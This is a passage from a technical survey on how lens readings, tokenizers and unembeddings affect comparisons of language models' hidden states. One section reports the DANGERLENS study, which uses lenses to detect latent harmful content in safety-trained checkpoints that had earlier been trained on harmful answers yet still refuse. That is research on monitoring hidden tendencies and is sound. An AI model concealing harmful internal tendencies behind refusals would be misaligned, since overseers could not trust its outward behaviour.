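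Untrained models come close to this case. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, point out that under modern set-ups a randomly initialized model gives nearly equal probability to every token. Its loss per token is about $\log V$, so the model with the smallest vocabulary looks best although none has learned anything.

Dividing by $\log V$ is an obvious correction for vocabulary size, but it corrects only the scale, according to *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), which applies it to losses on image tokens. Tokenizers of different designs remain uncalibrated even at the same vocabulary size. The study's conditions also favored the correction, because all seven tokenizers used their tokens almost evenly, with a measured entropy within 1.3% of the maximum, whereas tokens are used far less evenly in text.

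Dividing the entropy of a lens reading by the maximum possible for its vocabulary suits nearly flat distributions, but it distorts concentrated ones and can create a difference where there was none. If two models both split their probability evenly between two words, both readings have an entropy of exactly 1 bit. After the division, the result is 0.067 for a vocabulary of 32,000 and 0.056 for one of 256,000.

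### Extending Llama 2's vocabulary

Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, built Swallow from Llama 2. They added 11,176 Japanese tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary, which cut the number of tokens in their Japanese corpus by 56.2%. Each new token needed a row in the embedding matrix and another in the unembedding matrix. They initialized each row as the average of the rows for the tokens that Llama 2's original tokenizer used for the same string. Then they trained the whole model on about 100 billion more tokens, 90% of them Japanese.

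The averaging rule makes it possible to calculate what the extension does before any further training. Take a Japanese word that Llama 2 writes in two pieces, and a state that gives these pieces the logits 4 and 2. The English word for the same thing gets 4.5, and the exponentials of all the other logits sum to 100. Then

$$Z = e^4 + e^2 + e^{4.5} + 100 \approx 252.0$$

Before the new token is added, the first piece of the Japanese word has a probability of 21.7% and the English word has 35.7%. The new token's row is the average of the two old rows, so its logit is the average of their logits, which is 3. Adding $e^3 \approx 20.1$ brings $Z$ to 272.1.

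| Reading | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English word | 35.7% | 33.1% |
| Japanese first piece | 21.7% | 20.1% |
| New Japanese token | none | 7.4% |
| First piece and new token together | 21.7% | 27.4% |

The hidden state is the same in both columns. The probability assigned to Japanese rises if we count every token that starts the Japanese word and falls if we count only the first piece. A researcher who looks up the word with the extended tokenizer will find the new token and report 7.4%, a third of the earlier figure. The odds between the English word and the first piece stay at 1.65 to 1. Adding the token raises the entropy if it was below about 5.1 bits and lowers it if it was above.

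One new token has a modest effect, but Swallow gained thousands. Suppose the 100 in the sum comes from a hundred tokens with a logit of 0, and the vocabulary also gains a hundred tokens, each joining the Japanese first piece to one of those tokens. If each new token starts with a logit of 2, the English word falls to 8.9%, and the tokens that begin with the Japanese piece together reach 80.5%. These numbers are hypothetical, and the effect on real logits may be much smaller.

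If a new token's unembedding row starts as the average of its pieces' rows, its logit is the average of their logits and cannot exceed the largest of them. Adding the token therefore doesn't change the top token in a lens reading at first. Further training changes the rows, and the new token can then outrank all of its pieces.

The calculation also assumes that the prompt is split with the old tokenizer. The extended tokenizer would split Japanese text differently, which would change the hidden states. The Jacobian lens's matrix doesn't involve the unembedding, so the extension affects only the last step of that lens. A tuned lens would need refitting, because it is trained to match the model's final distribution, which now covers more tokens. Lens readings of the finished Swallow show more Japanese than those of Llama 2, but training had by then changed both the hidden states and the unembedding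 rows, and we can't use algebra to work out how much each contributed to the difference.

### Words of several tokens

Many words have no token of their own, so a researcher needs a rule for scoring them. Fujii and colleagues give the example of 猫 ("cat"), which Llama 2 splits into three tokens, one for each byte of the character's encoding.

The simplest rule scores only the first token. In UTF-8, 4,096 characters share the first byte of 猫 ("cat"), so for Llama 2 this rule gives the probability that the output starts with one of those characters. In a vocabulary that has a token for 猫, it gives the probability of "cat". First-token scoring therefore tends to produce higher scores for the vocabulary with shorter pieces.

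Zhong and colleagues multiply instead. They worked with two-character words, because single characters in Japanese and Chinese are often ambiguous. A word made of the tokens $v_1, \dots, v_n$ gets the score

$$P_\ell = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\ell(v_i \mid \mathrm{prompt}, v_1, \dots, v_{i-1})$$

at layer $\ell$. This rule is biased the other way. If all the factors are equal, a word of one token passes a threshold of 0.1 when its factor reaches 0.1. A word of two tokens needs factors of 0.32, and a word of three needs 0.46. If the readings strengthen with depth, the longer word will seem to arrive later. Taking the $n$th root would remove the penalty for length, but it would also give a word credit for pieces that its spelling makes obvious.

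When a word spans several tokens, its probability is a product of token probabilities, each read from a different hidden state. From the second token on, the model has already received the earlier tokens of the word as input. Reading a three-token word at layer 20 therefore uses three layer-20 states, rather than the one used for a single-token word.

Whether this is a fault depends on the trait. If the trait is what the model would output with computation stopped at layer 20, the product under the logit lens is correct, because it is the probability that the shortened model would write those tokens in that order. If the trait is a concept in the state at the end of the prompt, only the first factor comes from that state. The product has no clear meaning under the Jacobian lens, because that lens's probabilities are not next-token predictions.

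A word can also be written with more than one sequence of tokens. After the extension in the example above, a model could write the Japanese word as the new token or as the two old pieces, but a score based on the tokenizer's own encoding counts only the new token. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, had the same problem when comparing outputs across model families. One model may continue "The president of the US is Joe" with the token "Biden" and another with "Bi" and "den". They had each model generate at least four tokens and compared the first four characters, which are "Bide" for both.

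### Converting readings to bytes or characters

A text has the same bytes and characters whichever tokenizer splits it, so they give two models a common set of outcomes. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) gives the basic step in code. The probability that the next byte is B is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that begin with B. For the byte after that, one keeps only those tokens, groups them by their second byte and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. This needs only one distribution over tokens, so it works on a lens reading of a single hidden state.

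Past the end of a token, the conversion depends on which token comes next, so one has to run the model again. Many token sequences can also spell the same text. For final outputs, these problems have exact solutions. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that one can convert a model over tokens into a statistically equivalent model over bytes. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives exact and approximate algorithms for converting to characters. The approximation was accurate on four public models, even with a small computing budget.

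Two other methods come from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich) uses the merge structure of byte-pair encoding to compute the teacher's probabilities under the student's vocabulary. If the student's vocabulary is a subset of the teacher's, the result is exact and takes a constant number of model runs per token. For arbitrary vocabularies, the paper gives a lossless procedure and a faster approximation.

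Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025), in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, run both tokenizers on the same text and find chunks that start and end at token boundaries in both. They then train the student model to give each chunk the same probability as the teacher model does. A full comparison would cover infinitely many possible chunks, so they compare only the probability of the actual chunk and the total probability of all others.

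Even matching chunks can carry different information. If a vocabulary has a token for "World", the tokens "Hello" and "Worl" imply that the next letter is not "d". Minixhofer and colleagues partly correct for this by including the probability that the next token starts with a space or another boundary. Matching the outputs doesn't make the student's hidden states match the teacher's. They can train for that too, using a separate loss and a learned projection from one model's width to the other's.

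The usual score in this field is bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \text{tokens per byte} \times \text{bits per token}$$

Researchers often call bits per byte independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested that with models that give every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary means more bits per token and fewer tokens per byte, and the two effects don't cancel. The best score came from a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi text and 117,000 on Russian text. These differences came from what the tokenizers had learned from text, since a common string that forms a single token gets a higher probability. If one computed bits per byte from a lens at each layer, readings that were nearly uniform over the vocabulary would differ between models for the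 same reason.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no score can fully fix this, because none can meet three desirable conditions at once. Only the true distribution should score best, models with the same predictions should tie, and untrained models should tie. But untrained models with different tokenizers generally make different predictions about text. If the text followed one model's predictions, that model would have to score better than the other, so the two could not tie. Bits per byte does not make untrained models tie. Measuring each model's improvement over its own tokenizer's baseline does, but it can give identical predictions different scores.

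Their analysis of multiple-choice questions offers some support for using logit differences. They split the loss on a correct answer into the loss for giving any of the listed options and the loss for choosing the right one among them. Across 49 released models, differences between tokenizers were mostly in the first part, which depends on the options' total probability. The second part, which depends only on their relative probabilities, varied less. When the models had to answer with a letter, however, they all performed at chance, which left the second part little room to vary, so the result for full answer texts is better evidence.

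None of these conversions alone makes intermediate readings comparable, as the Swallow example shows. Assume that only the Japanese first piece and the new token begin with that piece's bytes. Converted to bytes, the reading is then 21.7% before the extension and 27.4% after it, although the hidden state is the same and the conversion is exact both times.

At the final layer this change is real, because the extended model would start the Japanese word more often. Further training would correct this if the word didn't appear that often in the text. Training compares the final output with actual text, so it pulls two good models toward the same byte probabilities whatever their vocabularies. It makes no such comparison at layer 20. Converting the layer-20 readings to byte probabilities puts them in the same format, but in psychometric terms their loadings and intercepts can still differ.

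### What identifiability theorems prove

Another way to justify comparisons would be to prove that two models with the same outputs must have the same hidden states. Theorems of this kind exist, under the name of *identifiability*. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two models that give the same probabilities to the same set of outputs for every input. Logit differences must then agree:

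$$(w'_a - w'_b)\cdot x' = (w_a - w_b)\cdot x$$

For states of width $d$, we take $d$ such equations, using pairs of tokens whose row differences are linearly independent in each model. Solving them gives $x' = Ax$ with a single invertible matrix $A$ for all inputs, so the final states of the two models are the same up to a linear transformation. The proof requires at least $d+1$ tokens, and large language models have many more than that.

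*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) later relaxed some of the conditions. It allows models of different widths and obtains a linear relation between the parts of the states that affect the output, but the models still share one dictionary of tokens.

Nielsen and colleagues study models whose outputs are close but not equal. An earlier paper, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), constructed models with a small KL divergence between their outputs but very dissimilar final states. The 2026 paper shows that close logits do guarantee similar final states for models with the same number of tokens and the same width. KL divergence also bounds the distance between logits if no probability falls below some $\tau$, but the bound multiplies the divergence by $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$. Since $\tau$ can be at most $1/V$ for a vocabulary of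 $V$ tokens, this factor is at least about 14 million when $V$ is 32,000.

These results concern only the last layer, while lenses are mainly of interest for the layers before it. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, cover intermediate layers. If training determines a model's outputs, then two trainings of that model yield intermediate states that agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

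$$\epsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L + L^2}\,\Delta$$

Here $L$ measures how much the remaining layers stretch or squeeze distances, and $c_D$ and $\Delta$ are constants that don't depend on the model. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on $L$ is hard to test. Even with no error, the theorem would not guarantee that logit-lens readings stay the same, because it allows a different rotation at each layer, and a rotation leaves the readings unchanged only if the unembedding is rotated the same way.

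*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) applies similar theory to the influence of each input token on a model. It reports that agreement between two models falls as their logits diverge, which is what the theorem predicts. The test used 26 pairs of models, and the models in each pair shared a tokenizer.

None of these theorems covers two models with different vocabularies. The proof by Roeder and colleagues uses only logit differences, so it could extend to any $d+1$ suitable tokens that both vocabularies contain, provided the models agreed on the odds between those tokens. Even two perfect models generally wouldn't. Suppose a text continues with "music" 30% of the time, "musical" 20% and "art" 50%. If a vocabulary has no token for "musical" and splits it into "music" and "al", a perfect model gives the token "music" 50%, the same as "art". If the vocabulary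 has a token for "musical", a perfect model gives "music" only 30%. The logit difference between "music" and "art" is therefore 0 in one model and −0.51 in the other. Adding tokens to a finished model preserves the logit differences between its existing tokens, but training each model with its own vocabulary generally doesn't, so words that form a single token in both vocabularies are a less reliable basis for comparison than they seem.

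## Experiments that change the lens and keep the hidden state

Applying two lenses to the same hidden state is one way to find out how much a reading depends on the lens. Since the state is identical, any difference between the readings must come from the lenses.

### Lenses fitted on English and on Chinese

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues changed only the text used to fit a Jacobian lens. For each of two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, they fitted one lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones. They applied both lenses to the last position of the same 80 prompts, at four layers in the upper half of the model. One prompt states in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing and asks for the capital of the UK. From the same hidden state at layer 26 of Qwen, the English lens gives "London" as its top token and the Chinese lens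 gives 伦敦, the Chinese word for London.

The table shows how often two lenses had different top tokens for the same state. The four layers, from earliest to latest, are 21, 24, 26 and 29 for Qwen and 22, 26, 28 and 31 for Ministral.

| Model | Lenses compared | Earliest | | | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Jacobian, English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen | Jacobian, English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
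| Qwen | Ridge, English and Chinese | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen | Jacobian and ridge, both English | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| Ministral | Jacobian, English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral | Jacobian, two sets of English texts | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral | Jacobian, two sets of Chinese texts | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

On Ministral, He and colleagues fitted each language's lens twice, on different texts. Two lenses for the same language disagreed on 1–10% of prompts, while an English and a Chinese lens disagreed on 64–100%. So the language of the fitting texts matters far more than the choice of texts within a language. They didn't run this control on Qwen, but tripling the number of texts there changed the disagreement between languages by at most seven percentage points. Differences in script can't fully explain the disagreement, because English and German share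 an alphabet and the German comparison left out words that look alike in both languages.

They call this dependence on the fitting text *corpus conditionality*. A plausible cause is the averaging in the Jacobian lens. Suppose one direction in the hidden state stands for London in any language. Moving the hidden state along it makes the model more likely to write "London" in an English text and 伦敦 in a Chinese one. Each lens averages over its own corpus, so it keeps the effect typical of that corpus.

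The fitting text can also change which language a model seems to use. For each prompt, He and colleagues identified the most common script among the top tokens across layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, it was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This difference was less frequent with 300 fitting texts, and it did not appear on control prompts whose answers are digits or names written the same way in both languages. Gurnee and colleagues had taken English tokens on a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was computing in English, but the language of the tokens alone cannot establish that, because it can depend on the fitting text.

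### Two lenses fitted on the same text

Readings still differ when lenses are fitted on the same text by different methods. A ridge lens predicts the final hidden state from an intermediate one by linear regression, with a penalty on large coefficients. On Qwen, a Jacobian lens and a ridge lens fitted on the same English texts gave different top tokens on 49–92% of prompts.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains why the two methods can differ. The Jacobian lens averages the local slopes of the model's computation, while least squares finds the straight line that fits best over the whole range of inputs. A result known as Stein's lemma says that the two agree if the inputs follow a normal distribution. In one dimension,

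$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

where the left side is the average slope and the right side is the regression slope. Take $f(x) = x^3$. If $x$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, both slopes are 3. If $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 and the regression slope is 0.6. Both numbers describe the same curve correctly, but they answer different questions about it. Hidden states, with their rogue dimensions, are unlikely to be normal, so there is no reason to expect the two lenses to agree.

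### Splitting a word's score into features

Two lenses can disagree on the top token and still agree on much of the content, as when one ranks "London" first and the other ranks 伦敦, the Chinese name for the same city. To measure this shared content, He and colleagues built Sparse Readout Prism, which divides a token's score into contributions from parts that many tokens share.

It begins with the rows of the unembedding. One row serves every sense of "bug", the insect and the software fault alike, while "London" and 伦敦 have separate rows. The method writes each row as a sum:

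$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row. The vectors $d_i$, called features, are directions available to every row. The coefficient $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the row for token $v$, and most coefficients are zero. The remainder $r_v$ is what the features do not capture.

To find the features, the method subtracts $\mu$ from every row and scales each result to unit length. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each row from only a few items in a large dictionary. For Ministral, the dictionary has 131,072 features, and each row can use at most 256. The training penalizes errors in both the rebuilt rows and the logit of the model's top token, because equally large errors in a row can change its logit by very different amounts.

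With the dictionary in hand, one can split any score a lens produces. If $x$ is the state that the lens passes to the unembedding, then

$$w_v \cdot x = \mu \cdot x + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(d_i \cdot x) + r_v \cdot x$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution in logits. In a logit difference between two tokens, $\mu \cdot x$ cancels. For example, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The features contribute 20.43 logits to this difference and the remainder contributes −0.06. The largest contributions come from features for software defects.

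The dictionary depends only on the unembedding, so the same one works for an English and a Chinese lens. Suppose the rows for "London" and 伦敦 each consist of three units of a London feature plus one unit of a script feature, Latin for "London" and Chinese for 伦敦. Both lenses produce a state whose inner product with the London feature is 2. The English lens's state also has an inner product of 1 with the Latin-script feature and 0 with the Chinese-script feature, while the Chinese lens's state has 0 and 1. The English lens then gives "London" 7 and 伦敦 6, and the Chinese lens gives them 6 and 7. The top token differs, but the London feature contributes 6 of its 7 logits in both readings.

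Similar cases were common in the real data. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens on 75%. The 75% is inflated because it includes prompts on which both lenses chose the same token. When the tokens differed, the largest feature matched in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral, across all four layers.

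He and colleagues also compared all the contributions at once using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between an English and a Chinese lens averaged about 0.70 on both models. It was 0.98–0.99 between two lenses for the same language on Ministral, and below 0.10 between different concepts from the same type of task. The reading therefore changed less than the flip in the top token suggests, but a real change remains after allowing for translation. The agreement was weakest at the earliest layer tested, where the largest feature matched on only 26% of Qwen prompts.

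### Why the features do not give a common scale

The features reproduce the scores only approximately. He and colleagues tested six models on 8,009 logit differences and counted a reconstruction as good if it had the right sign and an error below half the true value. By that standard, 72–81% were good, depending on the model, compared with 58–67% for the best simpler method. The share fell to 23% among the smallest logit differences, where a slightly different lens could most easily change which token scores higher. On Gemma-4-E2B, the features explain 83% of the variance in the unembedding rows, but an unembedding rebuilt from the features keeps the original top token on only a third of states.

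The features also depend on the random seed used to train the dictionary. He and colleagues trained three dictionaries for Qwen3.5-2B at each of two sizes, varying only the seed within each size. For a comparison such as "bug" against "insect", they identified the tokens each dictionary associated with either side. When two dictionaries agreed on a token, the third recovered it 72–75% of the time, against 43–49% for a method based on nearby rows. But the directions differed a lot. The best-matching directions from two runs had a cosine similarity of only 0.31–0.34 in the larger dictionaries and 0.52–0.55 in the smaller ones. Two dictionaries can therefore reproduce the same score but attribute it to different features, so a claim about the largest feature holds only for the dictionary it came from.

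The method can compare two lenses on one model, but it does not put two models on a common scale, mainly because each dictionary comes from one model's unembedding. Feature 23180, which contributes most to both London readings on Qwen, does not correspond to feature 23180 on Ministral. One could pair features by their associated tokens, but only using tokens in both vocabularies, which are unreliable for matching. Even the matching rates of 44% and 60% are weak evidence about how the models compare, because He and colleagues allowed 128 features per row for Qwen and 256 for Ministral.

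### One pair of checkpoints, three lenses

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used lenses to compare models and then checked how far the result depended on the lens. It compared pairs of Qwen1.5 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One checkpoint in each pair had only safety training, while the other was trained on 1,000 harmful answers before the same safety training. Both refuse nearly all harmful requests.

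Yang and colleagues' score counts how many of a lens's top 20 tokens name a harmful goal or a means to it. A separate language model judges each token given only the prompt, the type of hazard and the token itself, without being told which checkpoint or lens produced it. The score averages over 800 prompts, four positions in the response, and the layers between 45% and 90% of depth. The lens comparison uses the same hidden states and saved responses for every lens, taken from one training run at each model size. The table shows the average count for the checkpoint with harmful training minus the average count for the other checkpoint.

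| Lens | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted separately on each checkpoint | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| One Jacobian lens from the original model, used on both | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |

Eight of the nine differences are positive, and the ninth is indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.017 to 0.005). The direction of the result is therefore fairly stable, but its size varies with the lens. At 4B, the largest value is nearly six times the smallest, and replacing the separate lenses with a shared one adds 0.181, more than the original difference. The choice of lens also changes how the effect varies with model size. The separate lenses show about the same effect at all three sizes, the shared lens shows more than twice as much at 4B as at 0.5B, and the logit lens shows none at 0.5B.

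Neither Jacobian figure is clearly better. With a shared lens, the difference can come only from the hidden states, the final normalization and the unembedding, but a lens fitted on the original model may suit one descendant better than the other. Separate lenses avoid this mismatch but may adapt to the change the researcher wants to detect. These two checkpoints are also much easier to compare than models from different developers, because they have the same architecture, tokenizer and starting weights.

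The choice of fitting text, however, hardly mattered in this study. Yang and colleagues refitted the 4B lenses on three separate sets of 333 generic texts and got differences of 0.117, 0.123 and 0.119. This is consistent with the Ministral results, where lenses fitted on different texts in the same language usually agreed.

Other measures that pool many readings are similarly stable. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) computes an aggregate score from Jacobian-lens states. Changing the fitting corpus left its ranking almost unchanged (rank correlations of 0.964–0.990), while replacing the lens with the raw hidden states or a simple compression of them lowered the correlations to 0.373–0.780. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted a lens on Qwen3-VL-8B with between 1 and 1,000 prompts and compared the geometry of its word directions across layers. One prompt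 was enough to show a broad division between early and late layers, and 100 prompts gave nearly the same pattern as 1,000. Dependence on the fitting corpus is therefore a serious problem for claims about particular words and their language, but probably a smaller one for broad patterns, at least when all the fitting texts are of a similar kind.

### Lenses on image patches

Some of the largest differences between lenses appear in vision-language models. In these models, an image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a vector, and a small connecting network maps that vector into the input space of a language model. The patch then has a hidden state at every layer, as a word does, so researchers can test whether a lens turns that state into words that fit the picture.

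Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, built nine such models from three language models and three image encoders. They trained only the connecting network and kept the other weights fixed. They also studied six existing models. On all fifteen, they compared three lenses that score a hidden state against a list of reference vectors and return the best matches:

- The logit lens uses the rows of the unembedding.
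- EmbeddingLens uses the rows of the embedding matrix.
- LatentLens uses hidden states from real sentences. Krojer and colleagues ran nearly three million image captions through each language model and stored the states of words in context at eight layers.

For each patch, OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether any of a lens's top five words fitted the picture. Its judgments agreed substantially with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On average across all models and layers, the logit lens gave a fitting word for 24% of patches, EmbeddingLens for 32% and LatentLens for 68%.

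The choice of lens also changed how the models compared. With EmbeddingLens, the models built on OLMo had fitting words for 34–62% of patches and those built on Qwen2 for fewer than 20%. One might conclude that OLMo represents images in words and Qwen2 does not. With LatentLens, nearly all nine models were between 60% and 85% at every layer. For four of them, Krojer and colleagues also trained a tuned lens:

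| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The OLMo model ranks first by a wide margin with the logit lens but third of four with LatentLens. The tuned lens mostly gave worse results than the logit lens. On the OLMo model it did better at early layers, but from layer 24 on it scored 31–44 percentage points lower.

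LatentLens's higher percentage does not make it the correct instrument, because part of the gap arises from the lenses measuring different things. For a patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned continuations such as "potato". The judge counts only words that fit the picture, which puts a lens for next-token predictions at a disadvantage. LatentLens's results also depend on its captions, because it can return only words that appear in them, and image captions are full of words for visible things. Its score was not very sensitive to the number of captions, though. The average over three models was 72% with all the stored states, 67% with a random 1% of them, and 58% with 0.1%.

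LatentLens also produced a false difference between models. Among the six existing models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B averaged 33–35%, while Molmo-7B-D averaged 86%. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the drops in these two models, and in Qwen2-VL-7B, to *hubs*, a few stored states that are the nearest match for most patches, whatever the picture shows. They corrected for this by standardizing each entry of the vectors, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, separately for patches and for caption words. All three models then stayed at roughly 50–80% across layers. A reader of the original results could have concluded that larger models represent images less in words, but much of the drop came from how the lens measured similarity.

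*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) reads hidden states through pictures instead of words. It uses models that can generate images, and inserts a hidden state from a text question into a short drawing request. Asked on which continent the biggest land animal lives, such a model answers "Africa" without mentioning an elephant, but the state at the word "animal" can produce a picture of one. In five models, the drawings showed the unmentioned object for at least two thirds of the questions that the model had answered correctly. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses put the object among their top ten words for at most four of the sixteen questions per model. A concept can therefore be present in a hidden state and absent from all three lens readings.

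Drawings are not a neutral standard either, because the results depend on how the state is carried into the drawing request. Braun and colleagues tried several methods and measured how often the unmentioned object appeared, averaged over three models. The rate was 11% with the model's final normalization, 25% with an unchanged copy, 27% with a Jacobian map and 33% with the rescaling they adopted.

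### How large a difference between models must be

To see what these results imply for comparisons, write the reading of model $m$ with lens $k$ as

$$y_{mk} = \theta_m + b_k + c_{mk}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the trait, $b_k$ is the shift that the lens gives every model, and $c_{mk}$ is the extra shift it gives this model in particular. If we use the same lens on models A and B, the difference between their readings is

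$$y_{Ak} - y_{Bk} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + (c_{Ak} - c_{Bk})$$

If a lens underestimates every model by the same amount, the error cancels when the models are compared, so only differences in the error distort the comparison. With the logit lens, the OLMo model with CLIP is 27.1 percentage points ahead of the Llama 3 model with DINOv2. Switching to LatentLens raises the OLMo figure by 38.0 points and the Llama 3 figure by 70.2. This 32.2-point difference is larger than the original lead, so the OLMo model ends up 5.1 points behind.

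Researchers should therefore attribute a difference between two models to the models only if it exceeds the difference that changing the lens makes on one model. This test is stricter than the algebra requires when the shift is the same for both models, but a researcher with only one lens can't know whether it is. The threshold depends on the claim. Changing the fitting language changed the apparent language of Qwen's middle layers on 39 of 80 prompts, or 49%. If one model looked English on 70% of prompts and another on 40%, the difference would be smaller than what the fitting text can produce within a single model. The threshold is lower for lenses fitted on the same kind of text, perhaps closer to the 1–10% disagreement between same-language lenses on Ministral. The comparison in DANGERLENS passes this test for direction, except for the smallest model, but fails it for size.

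If the lenses differ between models, even the common shift no longer cancels. *Silent Dissent* used ready-made Jacobian lenses for its Qwen and Llama models. The ready-made lens for Gemma came from the base model, so the study fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned model, using 100 sequences of Wikipedia text. To reduce the risk, it subtracted the score of a control word from each reading and also reported results from the base-model lens. Subtracting a control removes a shift that affects all words equally, but not one that favors particular words.

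The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses can agree with each other and still share a bias, because all three end with the model's own unembedding. If that matrix favors certain words, all three readings will too. Changing the lens can't reveal this bias, so testing for it requires changing the unembedding or the tokenizer.

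## Experiments that change the unembedding or the tokenizer and keep the rest

A language model learns its unembedding during training, along with all its other weights. Checkpoints from one training run therefore have different unembeddings for the same vocabulary, and one can decode the hidden states of one checkpoint with the unembedding of another. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, did this with the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints each. (He and Shen also led the work on Sparse Readout Prism.)

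### Three parts of a change in score

If both the normalized state $h$ and a token's row $w_v$ change between two checkpoints, the token's logit changes by

$$\Delta s_v = w_v \cdot \Delta h + \Delta w_v \cdot h + \Delta w_v \cdot \Delta h$$

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the unembedding, and the third from the two changes combined. The logits give only the sum of the three terms.

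Suppose a prompt has a plural subject, and the state at its end has two entries, (2, 1) at an early checkpoint and (2, 3) at a late one. The row for "are" minus the row for "is" changes from (−1, 1) to (0, 2). The table gives the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" for each combination of state and row difference.

| | Early unembedding | Late unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| Early state | −1 | 2 |
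| Late state | 1 | 6 |

A researcher who compares the two checkpoints sees only −1 and 6. The difference of 7 consists of 2 from the state, 3 from the unembedding and 2 from their combination. The unembedding's share is therefore ambiguous, because it is 3 if the unembedding changes first and 5 if the state changes first.

In this example, the late unembedding already gives "are" the higher score when applied to the early state. He and colleagues found a real case in Pythia-1B. After "The keys to the cabinet", the hidden state at training step 1,000 of 143,000 gives "is" the higher score with the unembedding from that step and "are" the higher score with the final unembedding. Across 320 similar prompts, the step-1,000 states produced the right verb 80.0% of the time with their own unembedding and 92.5% of the time with the final one.

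The gain from using the final unembedding on this task, however, depends on the exact orientation of its rows. The coordinates of a model's vectors can rotate during training, so He and colleagues also rotated the final unembedding to bring its rows as close as possible to those of step 1,000. Accuracy then fell to 56.6%, close to chance, possibly because a rotation fitted to about 50,000 rows need not preserve the one direction that separates "is" from "are".

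The results for ordinary next-token prediction are more robust. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 unembedding lowered the average loss by 1.50 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) per token for step-256 states and by 0.15 for step-512 states. On a smaller sample, an intermediate unembedding still did best after He and colleagues corrected for differences in rotation, scale and row length. The benefit varied greatly by language. The table shows the best unembedding for step-256 states in six of the nine languages.

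| Language | Step of the best unembedding | Gain over the model's own, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| English | 512 | 0.05 |
| Russian | 512 | 1.03 |
| Japanese | 2,000 | 1.15 |
| Chinese | 1,000 | 1.25 |
| Hindi | 1,000 | 2.04 |
| Thai | 2,000 | 2.54 |

Pythia's training text is almost all English, and at step 256 its unembedding lags far less for English than for the other languages. Reading the model through that unembedding so understates what its states support in Thai or Japanese, relative to English. The step-1,000 unembedding is best on average but makes English predictions 0.73 nats worse, so no single unembedding in this experiment is neutral between languages.

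Swaps are also sensitive to how each checkpoint divides scale between the unembedding and the learned factor in the normalization, because they replace only the unembedding. Individual checkpoints can give odd results, possibly for this reason. For Pythia-1B states from step 47,000, the loss is 2.50 nats with the unembedding from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000.

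### A measure that bypasses the unembedding

He and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property directly from the hidden state. In the agreement tasks, the probe predicts whether the subject is singular or plural. The table compares its accuracy with how often an unembedding scores the right answer above the wrong one.

| Task and model | Probe before training | Probe, step 512 | Own unembedding, step 512 | Best other unembedding, step 512 | Own unembedding, end of training |
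|---|---|---|---|---|---|
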